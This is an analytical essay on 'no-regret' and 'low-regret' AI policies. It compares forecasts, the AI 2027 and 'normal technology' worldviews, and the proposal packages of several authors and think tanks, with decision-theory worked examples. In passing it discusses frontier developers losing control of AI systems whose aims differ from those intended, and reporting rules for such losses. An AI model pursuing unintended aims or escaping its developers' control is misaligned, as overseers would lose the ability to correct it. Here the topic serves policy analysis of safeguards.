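# No-regret and low-regret AI policies, and whether they hold up across forecasts

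## What "no-regret" and "low-regret" mean in AI policy

In AI policy, a no-regret measure is one that a government can adopt now without first deciding when, or whether, AI will transform society. A low-regret measure has small downsides if it proves unneeded and large benefits if it proves needed. The measures usually proposed as no-regret are incident reporting, transparency rules for AI companies, public capacity to test models, and technical staff in government. Some proposals add monitoring of the computing power that companies use to train models, which is more contentious. Discussions of these measures often mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that tests advanced AI models, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which does similar work for the British government.

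Both labels are appealing because forecasts disagree widely. Some well-informed people think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is a few years away, while others think it is several decades away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) forecast AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks full automation is as likely as not to happen by 2040.

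The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives even later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel when most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Superforecasters, who have a strong record at prediction, gave 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the year by which experts give it a 50% chance overall must be some years later.

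These forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones, and because the panel answered before the autumn evidence that changed Patel's mind. But forecasters also disagreed widely on the same question in the same conversation. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI systems will speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%.

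The forecasts also change. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. His group uses the term to mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. A statute drafted around the group's August forecast would have looked slow by November. Redrafting it to fit the November forecast might make it look hasty in a year.

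In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He warns ministers against picking whichever credible date suits them, and compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. He also warns against waiting, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only crude responses remain. He advises planning for the whole range and hedging against an early date. Hedges normally have a downside, but the term "no-regret" implies that some have none.

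### Regret, and the comparison with doing nothing

In decision theory, the regret of a measure in a given scenario is the value of the best available measure in that scenario minus the value of the measure chosen.

In policy, a no-regret measure is usually one that is at least as good as doing nothing in every scenario considered: V(a, s) ≥ V(nothing, s) for every s. Such a measure can still have high regret in the technical sense, because another available option may have been much better.

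Take a household with an old boiler that may or may not last the winter. It will do one thing about it, or nothing. A service costs $100 and takes $120 off the gas bill, so it pays for itself even if the boiler was sound all along. Spare electric heaters cost $60 and are useless unless the boiler breaks. A new boiler is expensive but prevents the breakdown altogether. Suppose the results, compared with doing nothing, are these:

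| Choice | Boiler is sound | Boiler is about to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Service | +$20 | +$400 |
| Spare heaters | −$60 | +$300 |
| New boiler | −$1,500 | +$900 |

The service is a no-regret choice because the household gains in both columns. If the boiler is about to fail, though, the household would have been $500 better off with a new boiler, and that $500 is its regret. The heaters are a low-regret choice because the household loses a little in one column and gains much more in the other.

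The example also shows how much forecasting each label requires. The household can prefer the service to doing nothing without any opinion about how likely the boiler is to fail. It should prefer the heaters to doing nothing only if it thinks the chance of failure is above one in six, so a low-regret claim always depends on a rough estimate of probability, even if nobody states it. Choosing between the service and the new boiler requires a real forecast, because the new boiler is the better choice only if the chance of failure exceeds about 75%. Calling the service "no-regret" doesn't settle that last question and can make it easier to forget.

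"No-regret" also doesn't mean "cheap". The heaters are the cheapest option in the example but can still lose money. Insulation that costs $10,000 and saves $11,000 would be a no-regret purchase, though many households could not afford it.

### From climate policy to AI policy

The phrase was used earlier in climate policy. Governments in the 1990s faced a similar choice about whether to accept costs now to limit damage that was decades away and hard to estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined the term in its second assessment. According to the 1995 *Summary for Policymakers*, no-regrets measures are those whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, at least equal their cost to society, "excluding the benefits of climate change mitigation". The IPCC also called them "measures worth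 doing anyway".

This standard is demanding because a measure's side benefits alone must cover its cost, with its main purpose valued at zero. Even someone who thought the climate science entirely mistaken could accept a measure that met it. The IPCC nevertheless thought the opportunities were large, and reported agreement that energy efficiency could rise perhaps 10–30% above its existing trend over two to three decades at no net cost or at a profit.

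An economist will ask why nobody has already taken these savings if they are real. The IPCC answered that such opportunities depend on substantial failures in markets or institutions, and on governments being able to remove those failures at reasonable cost. Its *Third Assessment Report* (2001) traced much of the disagreement to a modelling assumption. Analysts who studied energy use sector by sector mostly assumed that the economy operates below its best possible efficiency, and so found measures that pay for themselves. Those who modelled the economy as a whole assumed that it was already efficient, which leaves little room for such measures. The result also depends on how side benefits are counted. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) states that these sometimes rival the costs of a measure, "adding to the no-regrets potential", but that estimates of them vary widely.

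The same question applies to AI. If a reporting system for AI incidents is worth having in every scenario, its supporters should be able to explain why companies have not built an adequate one on their own. One possible reason is that disclosing a failure embarrasses the company, while its competitors and the public get most of the benefit. Without an explanation like this, the claim that a measure costs society nothing is weak.

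Climate policy also shows that a no-regret measure can be unpopular, because a gain to society as a whole can still leave some people worse off. In 1995 the IPCC cited studies in which phasing out fuel subsidies cut global emissions by 4–18% and raised real incomes. On those figures, the phase-out is clearly a no-regret measure. Yet governments often keep such subsidies for social and distributional reasons, and the IPCC warned that they may be difficult to remove. It also held that the risk of net damage, risk aversion and the precautionary principle all gave reasons to go beyond no-regret measures.

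The phrase became prominent in AI policy in the spring of 2025. That March, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark applied it in the newsletter *Import AI 405* to policies he had been advocating, including independent testing of models. He called these minimal "no regret" actions, useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040, and contrasted them with "regretful actions", which make sense only if it arrives very soon. He wrote that his own list would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

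In April the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also used the term "no regret" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They applied it to several groups of policies that "will help regardless of the future of AI", including transparency requirements and building technical expertise in government. They hoped that experts with widely different beliefs about AI could agree on these policies.

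"No-regret" has a looser meaning in AI policy than in climate policy. The IPCC asked whether a measure would be worth its cost even if its climate benefits were ignored. Clark, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a measure would help under any forecast of AI. This is easier to satisfy, first because the benefits of reducing AI risks count. A system for reporting AI incidents can therefore qualify, even though it would be worth very little if AI caused no harm. Second, a measure can help even if its benefits are worth less than its cost. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals come close to the IPCC's standard, such as protecting the free press, which they defend on the ground that societies face other shocks besides AI. But much of what is called "no-regret" in AI policy is better described as low-regret, and the case for it depends on how small the cost is.

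### The two worldviews behind the forecasts

Most people who disagree about AI timelines also disagree about causes. Their worldviews are linked sets of assumptions about how AI develops, where its dangers arise and what government can do about them. Two worldviews have framed much of the discussion since April 2025, and a measure is no-regret only if it makes sense under both.

The first comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario which predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It expects this because of a feedback loop in AI research. Once AI systems do most of the programming and then most of the research at a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. A company could then make years of progress in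 months, even with the computer chips it already has. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027, which the group considered the single most likely year at the time, though their median dates were somewhat later. The gravest danger on this account arises inside the developer, which may lose control of systems whose aims differ from those it intended, or have them stolen by a rival state. Lifland and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to pause or slow the most advanced development. The scenario's record so far is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026, and by July the figure was about 75%. In November, after METR's estimate, the group calculated that AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario had predicted for five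 months later.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have profound effects, on the scale of electricity or the internet, but over decades. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the path from laboratory to society into stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Their main example is electrification, which barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factories gained little until their owners had redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and dangers arise mainly when people use it, which gives institutions many points at which to intervene. They therefore want policy to build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and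 recover from harm. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they stressed that they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Even AI that redesigns itself would still face external limits, such as regulation and the time that experiments on people take.

The 2026 news of faster AI research is strong evidence for the first half of the *AI 2027* argument, the feedback loop. It is much weaker evidence for the second half, the rapid passage from a laboratory result to a changed society, and only that half directly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor. They have still made some concessions on the feedback loop. In July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)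 took that possibility seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and set out to measure it. They reported that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, citing expert reviewers' rejection of the agents' papers, and they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating the two worldviews as ends of a scale and planning for the middle. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they describe the two as different causal accounts and warn that mixing them risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They add that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. Kapoor and colleagues later replaced the single scale with a chart whose two axes are how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. They place themselves high on both,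 while people who expect superintelligence to easily overcome the obstacles are high only on the first.

A planner can still average the dates, and Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than blend the probability curves of several experts who disagree. But the planner can't average the experts' accounts of what would cause harm, and a policy works by acting on those causes. For example, a law requiring companies to report harm from AI products already on the market would cover much of what worries Narayanan and Kapoor. Kokotajlo and his colleagues most want governments to hear about a loss of control inside a developer's own data centre, which could happen months before any product went on sale, and the law would miss it.

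## The proposed packages and where they differ

Four packages published between March 2025 and August 2026 contain most of the measures that people now call no-regret or low-regret. Clark wrote one, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote another, and Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI set out a third in an essay. The longest, with 23 recommendations, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The packages overlap a good deal, but their writers are trying to avoid different kinds of regret, which explains many of the items that appear on only one list.

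### How each package selects its measures

Clark selects by date, and names four areas that are useful on any timeline:

- outside organisations that measure and evaluate AI models
- government monitoring of the economy, so that officials can see the changes AI causes
- chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- security at frontier developers

Clark's list of "regretful" actions includes stronger versions of two of his no-regret ones. He considers investing in security no-regret, but security strict enough to make a developer's staff miserable regretful, because it would slow progress and companies might later abandon it. He considers building up outside evaluators no-regret, but a legal duty to submit models for testing before release regretful, because it adds friction and could provoke a backlash. He saw a preview of that backlash in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety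 bill that was vetoed. Whether he considers testing no-regret therefore depends on how much of it a government demands.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute applies two tests to policies. The first is robustness, meaning that a policy should stay helpful, or at least harmless, if its assumptions are wrong. The second is value pluralism, meaning that people with very different values should be able to accept the policy, and that it should not restrict freedom on grounds they could reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to weigh outcomes by their probability, arguing that estimates of AI risk rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and so amount to personal judgement.

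They sort their proposals into four groups and call three of them no-regret:

- **Broad social resilience:** protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Foundations for policy and technical defences:** research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- **Direct safeguards:** early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers, reporting of adverse events and whistleblower protection.

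The remaining group promotes competition and wide access to AI, for instance through open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these policies too, but do not call them no-regret.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions. Transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well later. A measure qualifies for their package if it gives governments better information or more usable powers with negligible harm to innovation.

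Their list begins with transparency rules and confidential reporting to government, with audits to come later. It also includes whistleblower protection, information-sharing between agencies and allies, model evaluations, better government hiring, and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They want agencies to be able to update legal definitions as technology changes. They oppose early or sweeping preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

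Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that, given what is at stake, even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth many times its cost. They accept that most of the package would be redundant if AI progress stalled. The package is therefore low-regret, and it depends only on the weak forecast that transformative AI within a decade is a real possibility. A reader who rejects that forecast can still want evaluations and whistleblower protection, but has no reason to spend almost without limit on them.

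IFP had a narrower purpose. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, which means deliberately managing the speed of the most advanced AI development, above all automated AI research. A month later Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, assessed the request for IFP. They found evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but much less about how far it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They therefore proposed preparations that meet five criteria. Each measure should:

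- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse

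Transparency and government capacity, the usual core of a no-regret list, account for only five of the 23 recommendations. Another is for CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Six concern verification, mostly technology that would let rival companies or countries check each other's chip use. Two would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, seven would extend the US lead over China, and two concern diplomacy.

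Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, has proposed a simpler rule. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that many measures against catastrophic risk also make AI products more reliable and reduce existing harms. He would start with these "robust" measures. His rule is close to the IPCC's because both justify measures in large part by their side benefits.

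*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses the most formal procedure. Evaluators judged more than 40 options against five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement, and CFG kept 20. These include special zones for building data centres and a jointly governed "CERN for AI" with enough computing power to train advanced models. But CFG warns governments against picking individual items, because some depend on others. The "CERN for AI", for example, would need the computing infrastructure that the zones are meant to provide. A measure that is useful only if a government adopts much of the rest of the list is not robust by itself.

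### What the lists have in common

The table compares the four packages with *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. "No" means that the list does not name the measure, not that its writers oppose it.

| Package | Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Model testing | Technical expertise in government | Security at developers | More electricity | On none of the other lists |
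|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, March 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Monitoring the economy; chip manufacturing |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025 (no-regret groups only) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Free press; labour markets; public understanding of AI |
| Joint statement, Asterisk, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Keeping AI from controlling critical systems |
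| Winter and Bullock, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Legal definitions that agencies can update; limits on preemption |
| IFP, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Export controls; verification technology; tracking chips; building data centres |

No measure is on all five lists, but transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, model testing and government expertise each appear on four. Clark names none of the disclosure rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not include model testing in their no-regret groups, although their early-warning systems might involve it. These five measures help governments and the public find out what is happening without restricting what companies may build, which makes them easier to accept for people who expect very different things from AI.

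Tracking AI chips and data centres, the most contentious of the usual candidates, appears only on IFP's list. The joint statement leaves out export controls, electricity supply and open models. The two sides' other writings show that at least some of these items are in dispute, though the omissions alone do not prove disagreement.

### Export controls and the US lead

IFP argues that a longer lead over China would give the United States time to manage the risks of automated AI research. In August 2026 IFP estimated that the US had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, which kept US models about eight months ahead. The US advantage in producing computing power was much larger, at 50–100 times. IFP blames the gap between the two ratios on approved chip sales, smuggling, weak enforcement against foreign chip factories that may supply Chinese front companies, and Chinese companies'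 legal use of US chips through cloud services.

It calculates that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the US advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Preventing Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of US models could add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years. US companies could then move computing power from automated research to safety work and commercial products, and the government would have a stronger position in negotiations.

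Narayanan and Kapoor class export controls as nonproliferation, policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. In 2025 they argued that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence but would make ordinary risks worse, because it would leave fewer companies in the market. When many products depend on the same model, one weakness in that model exposes them all. Computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in a similar way in the 2000s.

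They were milder about chip controls in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calling them "a modest intervention" since countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods to protect a lead in innovation. But they still thought that controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open models and online access to the best closed ones keep the public at most a few months behind the frontier. If nonproliferation delays the spread of these capabilities by only a few months, they argued, governments should put resilience first.

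Much of this dispute is about how much a lead of a few months matters. If companies are about to automate AI research, an extra half-year before a rival catches up could decide whether they have time to make their systems safe, but it matters much less if AI's effects take decades to arrive. The safety benefit of export controls therefore depends heavily on the forecast, whereas the value of a low-regret measure is supposed to depend less on it.

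IFP replies that a US lead is good for national security in any case. It adds that chips are scarce, so every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for US organisations. These arguments make the controls low-regret for someone who already wants the US to stay ahead. They give a Chinese official no reason to agree, and a European official may have doubts, since CFG recommends that Europe reduce its own dependence on foreign technology. If controls intensify the rivalry, they could also help bring about a future that planners want to avoid, such as CFG's "Arms Race" scenario, in which governments tighten export controls and put competition before safety.

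The controls also do not clearly meet IFP's own criteria. The criteria call for targeting only dangerous development, but the controls block chips for a Chinese hospital as well as chips for dangerous research. They slow the spread of AI in China, and they satisfy the criterion about cautious countries only if the United States is more cautious than China.

### Chips, electricity and data centres

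Clark counts chip manufacturing and electricity generation as no-regret because they help companies build and secure better technology, no matter when powerful AI arrives. IFP also wants Congress to make it easier to build data centres and their power supply. It cites an Electric Power Research Institute projection that data centres could use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024. A new transmission project takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build.

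People who want AI development to slow down, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would reject this reasoning. MIRI's leaders wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Import AI 421*, Clark described a paper by MIRI researchers on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. For people who share MIRI's fears, building more chips and power plants would bring the danger closer. In the fast scenario it would be worse than doing nothing, so it could not be a no-regret policy.

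Clark has since expressed some sympathy for the other side of this argument. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) compared AI development to a car with an accelerator and no brake pedal, and welcomed IFP's recommendations because they would add pedals and instruments. Most of them would, but those on electricity and data centres would speed up AI development, as would part of Clark's own list. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would benefit from plentiful chips and power, so his claim that policies to supply them are no-regret deserves extra scrutiny.

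In the gradual scenario, the risk is instead that demand for AI disappoints and electricity customers end up paying for power lines to data centres that nobody built. To guard against this, IFP proposes that data-centre developers pay into an insurance pool. It also reports strong local opposition. In a recent Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and by August 2026 fourteen states were considering moratoria. In response, IFP proposes creating industrial zones that communities can choose to join in return for legally guaranteed benefits.

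Improving the general electricity grid comes closer to being a no-regret policy, since homes and factories use the grid too. Even Narayanan and Kapoor support this, although they do not list it among their no-regret policies. Chip factories and data centres built mainly for AI have fewer other uses, so their value depends much more on how AI develops.

### Open models

Narayanan and Kapoor support open models for much the same reasons that they distrust nonproliferation: wide access gives more people the means to defend themselves and reduces dependence on a few companies. But they acknowledge that such policies "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI". They recommend that governments pursue them cautiously for now and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

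This advice relies on a judgement about how likely superintelligence is, yet Narayanan and Kapoor hold that such estimates have no sound basis. Changing course would also be more difficult than lifting an export control, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. IFP notes that an open model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, would make those skills permanently available to anyone who could pay for the computing power.

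The danger of an open release depends partly on what is already public. Clark describes how the startup Thinking Machines tested its open model Inkling before release. Four outside organisations examined the model, and the company retrained versions of it to comply with harmful requests, as a malicious user might. The company found that these versions were comparable to existing open models and gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which suggests that the release added little danger. This comparison would offer no reassurance about the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because no existing open model would match it. Thinking Machines has suggested releasing models in stages, from online access to the model itself, which would at least give the company time to stop.

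Narayanan and Kapoor use the label more strictly than IFP does. They don't apply it to a policy they favour, because that policy could do harm if they are wrong about AI. By the same standard, export controls and data-centre construction would not qualify as no-regret. IFP claims only that its measures are low-regret, but critics of these two measures expect them to cause large losses.

### Which of IFP's criteria are about forecasts?

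Only one of the five criteria directly concerns forecasts. Under it, a measure should cost little, or do some good anyway, if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. This criterion covers whether people would regret the measure if the danger never came, but not whether the measure could make things worse if the danger did come. It therefore doesn't address the objection that more data centres speed up dangerous AI.

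IFP's criterion about serious and irreversible harm sets a priority, but it also implies that such harm comes mainly from the development of AI, where Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the gravest dangers to arise. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with what people do with AI, including terrorism, attacks on democracy and, most commonly, business practices that increase inequality. Measures chosen by IFP's criterion could fail to address many of those practices.

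Whether to protect the spread of existing AI is mainly a value judgement. The joint statement in Asterisk supports protecting it and calls the spread of AI through the economy "generally good", but a worker who expects to lose a job to AI may disagree, no matter when transformative AI arrives. The criterion about cautious companies and countries concerns fairness and incentives and makes sense under any forecast, though somebody still has to decide who is being cautious.

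The final criterion reflects distrust of government, and of companies that could gain power through regulation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the IFP report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, "especially given the risk that government regulation is implemented counterproductively". Their criteria are meant to guard against bad regulation as well as a mistaken forecast.

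Winter and Bullock have a similar concern. They consider the objection that regulators who are given new powers will find too many reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that most of their proposed measures are hard to abuse because they gather information or build expertise. But they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They point to the US Department of War, which in their view appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They recognise that a government might need the same powers in a real AI emergency. Two people with identical forecasts could disagree about whether to grant them, depending on whether they worry more that the government will be unable to act or that it will act badly.

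Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets a similar standard for "extraordinary" interventions. The case for an intervention must be stronger if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Only the first of these conditions has much to do with forecasting, so a measure can be missing from these lists for reasons unrelated to timelines. For example, someone who expects officials to abuse a licensing system for frontier developers would reject it under IFP's final criterion even if everyone agreed that transformative AI would arrive next year.

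## How to test a measure across scenarios

A fair test has to vary both how fast AI develops and how the officials who gain new powers behave, because trust in government matters as well as forecasts. The test has six steps.

The first step is to state the measure precisely. "Transparency" is too vague to test, because it could mean anything from a yearly brochure to open access to a company's files. A planner could instead test a rule that requires a frontier developer to tell CAISI within 72 hours of losing control of a model, whether or not the model is on sale. That rule specifies who has to act and how quickly, so the planner can estimate roughly what it will cost them.

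The second step is to choose what to compare the measure with. The obvious baseline, doing nothing, is harder to define for AI than for climate change. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) pointed out that economists can describe a world without climate policy fairly clearly, because polluters have little reason of their own to cut emissions. AI companies do some safety work anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. The baseline also includes existing law. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York already make frontier developers publish their policies on catastrophic risk, so a federal version deserves credit only for what it adds. The planner should also compare the measure with the strongest alternative, even if the measure's supporters dislike it.

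Third, the planner sets the scenarios. In the fast scenario, companies largely automate AI research by about 2030 and transformative effects follow within a few years. In the gradual scenario, AI keeps improving but its effects spread through society over decades. Each scenario needs one version in which the government uses its powers well and another in which it abuses them. For the 72-hour rule, the four cells might look like this:

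| | Government uses its powers well | Government abuses its powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast scenario** | Officials learn of a loss of control early enough to warn other companies and contain it | Officials keep the report secret and use it as an excuse to take over the model |
| **Gradual scenario** | Officials receive few serious reports and use them to improve ordinary safety rules | Officials use trivial reports to punish companies that have criticised them |

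A fast path need not be dangerous. IFP thinks that fully automating AI research might only keep progress going at its current rate. Even if progress does speed up, the systems might stay under control. Strict licensing would then delay some benefits without preventing a disaster, so it would rate about as badly as in the gradual scenario. But better unemployment insurance would be useful on any fast path where many people lost their jobs.

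The fourth step is to list the benefits and drawbacks in each cell and to name whoever must act for the benefit to appear. A report prevents harm only if someone reads it, understands it and has the authority to respond. If nobody in government can do that, the reporting rule will help only if the government also hires someone who can. Some drawbacks are easy to overlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, observes that a failure to prepare would be obvious afterwards, whereas "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". The evidence a policy produces is also easy to overlook as a benefit, and Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggest judging every AI policy partly by it.

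Fifth, the planner asks whether the government can undo the measure. Repealing a law may be difficult. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, and they expect regulation to be "stickier" than people think. Some effects also outlast the law, such as an agency's leak of a trade secret. But doing nothing can also be irreversible. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence "offers no second chances", and that rules must therefore come before companies deploy it.

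The last step is to find the probability at which the verdict changes. Suppose one measure does better than another by an amount G in the fast scenario and worse by an amount L in the gradual one. If p is the probability of the fast scenario, the two measures are equally good when pG = (1 − p)L, which gives p = L / (G + L). In the boiler example, the threshold for the spare heaters was 60 / (300 + 60), or one in six. The planner then needs to judge only whether the fast scenario is more or less likely than the threshold. Most people will reach the same verdict if the threshold is 2%, but disagreement about timelines matters a great deal if it is 40%.

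### A worked example

Suppose a government can do nothing, adopt a light reporting rule, or adopt strict licensing, under which developers need permission to train or release powerful models. The payoffs below are invented, in billions of dollars, and based on the assumptions that the fast scenario is dangerous and that the government behaves well. Regret is again measured against the best option in the same scenario.

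| Option | Payoff, fast | Payoff, gradual | Regret, fast | Regret, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | 60 | 0.1 |
| Light reporting rule | −90 | +0.1 | 50 | 0 |
| Strict licensing | −40 | −20 | 0 | 20.1 |

The reporting rule beats doing nothing by $10 billion in the fast scenario and by $0.1 billion in the gradual one, so it is a no-regret measure in the usual sense. Decision theorists would say that it dominates doing nothing. Manski (2026) reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that they agree nobody should choose a dominated option. He writes that the "fundamentally hard part" is choosing among the options that remain.

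Here the remaining options are reporting and licensing. In the fast scenario, the reporting rule leaves the country $50 billion worse off than licensing would have. Whether to accept that risk depends on p. The two options have the same expected payoff when

−90p + 0.1(1 − p) = −40p − 20(1 − p)

50p = 20.1(1 − p)

p = 20.1 / 70.1 ≈ 0.287

Licensing is therefore the better choice if the fast scenario is more than about 29% likely. Erdil put the chance of a sharp acceleration in AI research at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If those estimates are used as the probability of the fast scenario, someone with Erdil's forecast should choose reporting and someone with Kokotajlo's should choose licensing, although both should prefer reporting to doing nothing.

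The 29% refers to a path that is both fast and dangerous. If half of all fast paths turned out harmless, with the same payoffs as the gradual scenario, the chance of a fast path would have to exceed 57% before licensing was the better choice. So two people who agreed on timelines could still disagree about licensing if one thought AI was easier to control than the other did.

The most doubtful number in the table is the −40, which assumes that licensing prevents much of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect licensing to backfire, as they do other forms of nonproliferation, partly because only a few companies' researchers would have the access that safety research requires. Changing that one number gives:

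| Payoff of licensing in the fast scenario | Regret of the reporting rule in the fast scenario | Licensing is the better bet if the fast scenario is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 50 | 29% |
| −70 | 20 | 50% |
| −85 | 5 | 80% |
| −95 | 0 | never |

In the bottom row, licensing does less good than reporting even in the fast scenario, which could happen if a government gave licences only to its friends. The reporting rule is then the best option in both scenarios, so its regret is zero in the technical sense too.

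A measure can be no-regret compared with doing nothing without being no-regret compared with the best alternative, and the two claims need different evidence. For the first, an advocate of a reporting rule need only show that the rule does some good in each scenario. The second also requires showing that licensing, and every other serious option, would do no better. Narayanan and Kapoor could consistently make the second claim about reporting, because they expect strict controls to backfire. Clark could not make it about his own no-regret list, since he considers the list inadequate for a very early date.

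### Testing without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting a number on p. In a 2024 essay on risk probabilities, they cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the middle half of the experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. Track records cannot show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, distinguishing a perfect forecaster from one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1% would take about a hundred million forecasts.

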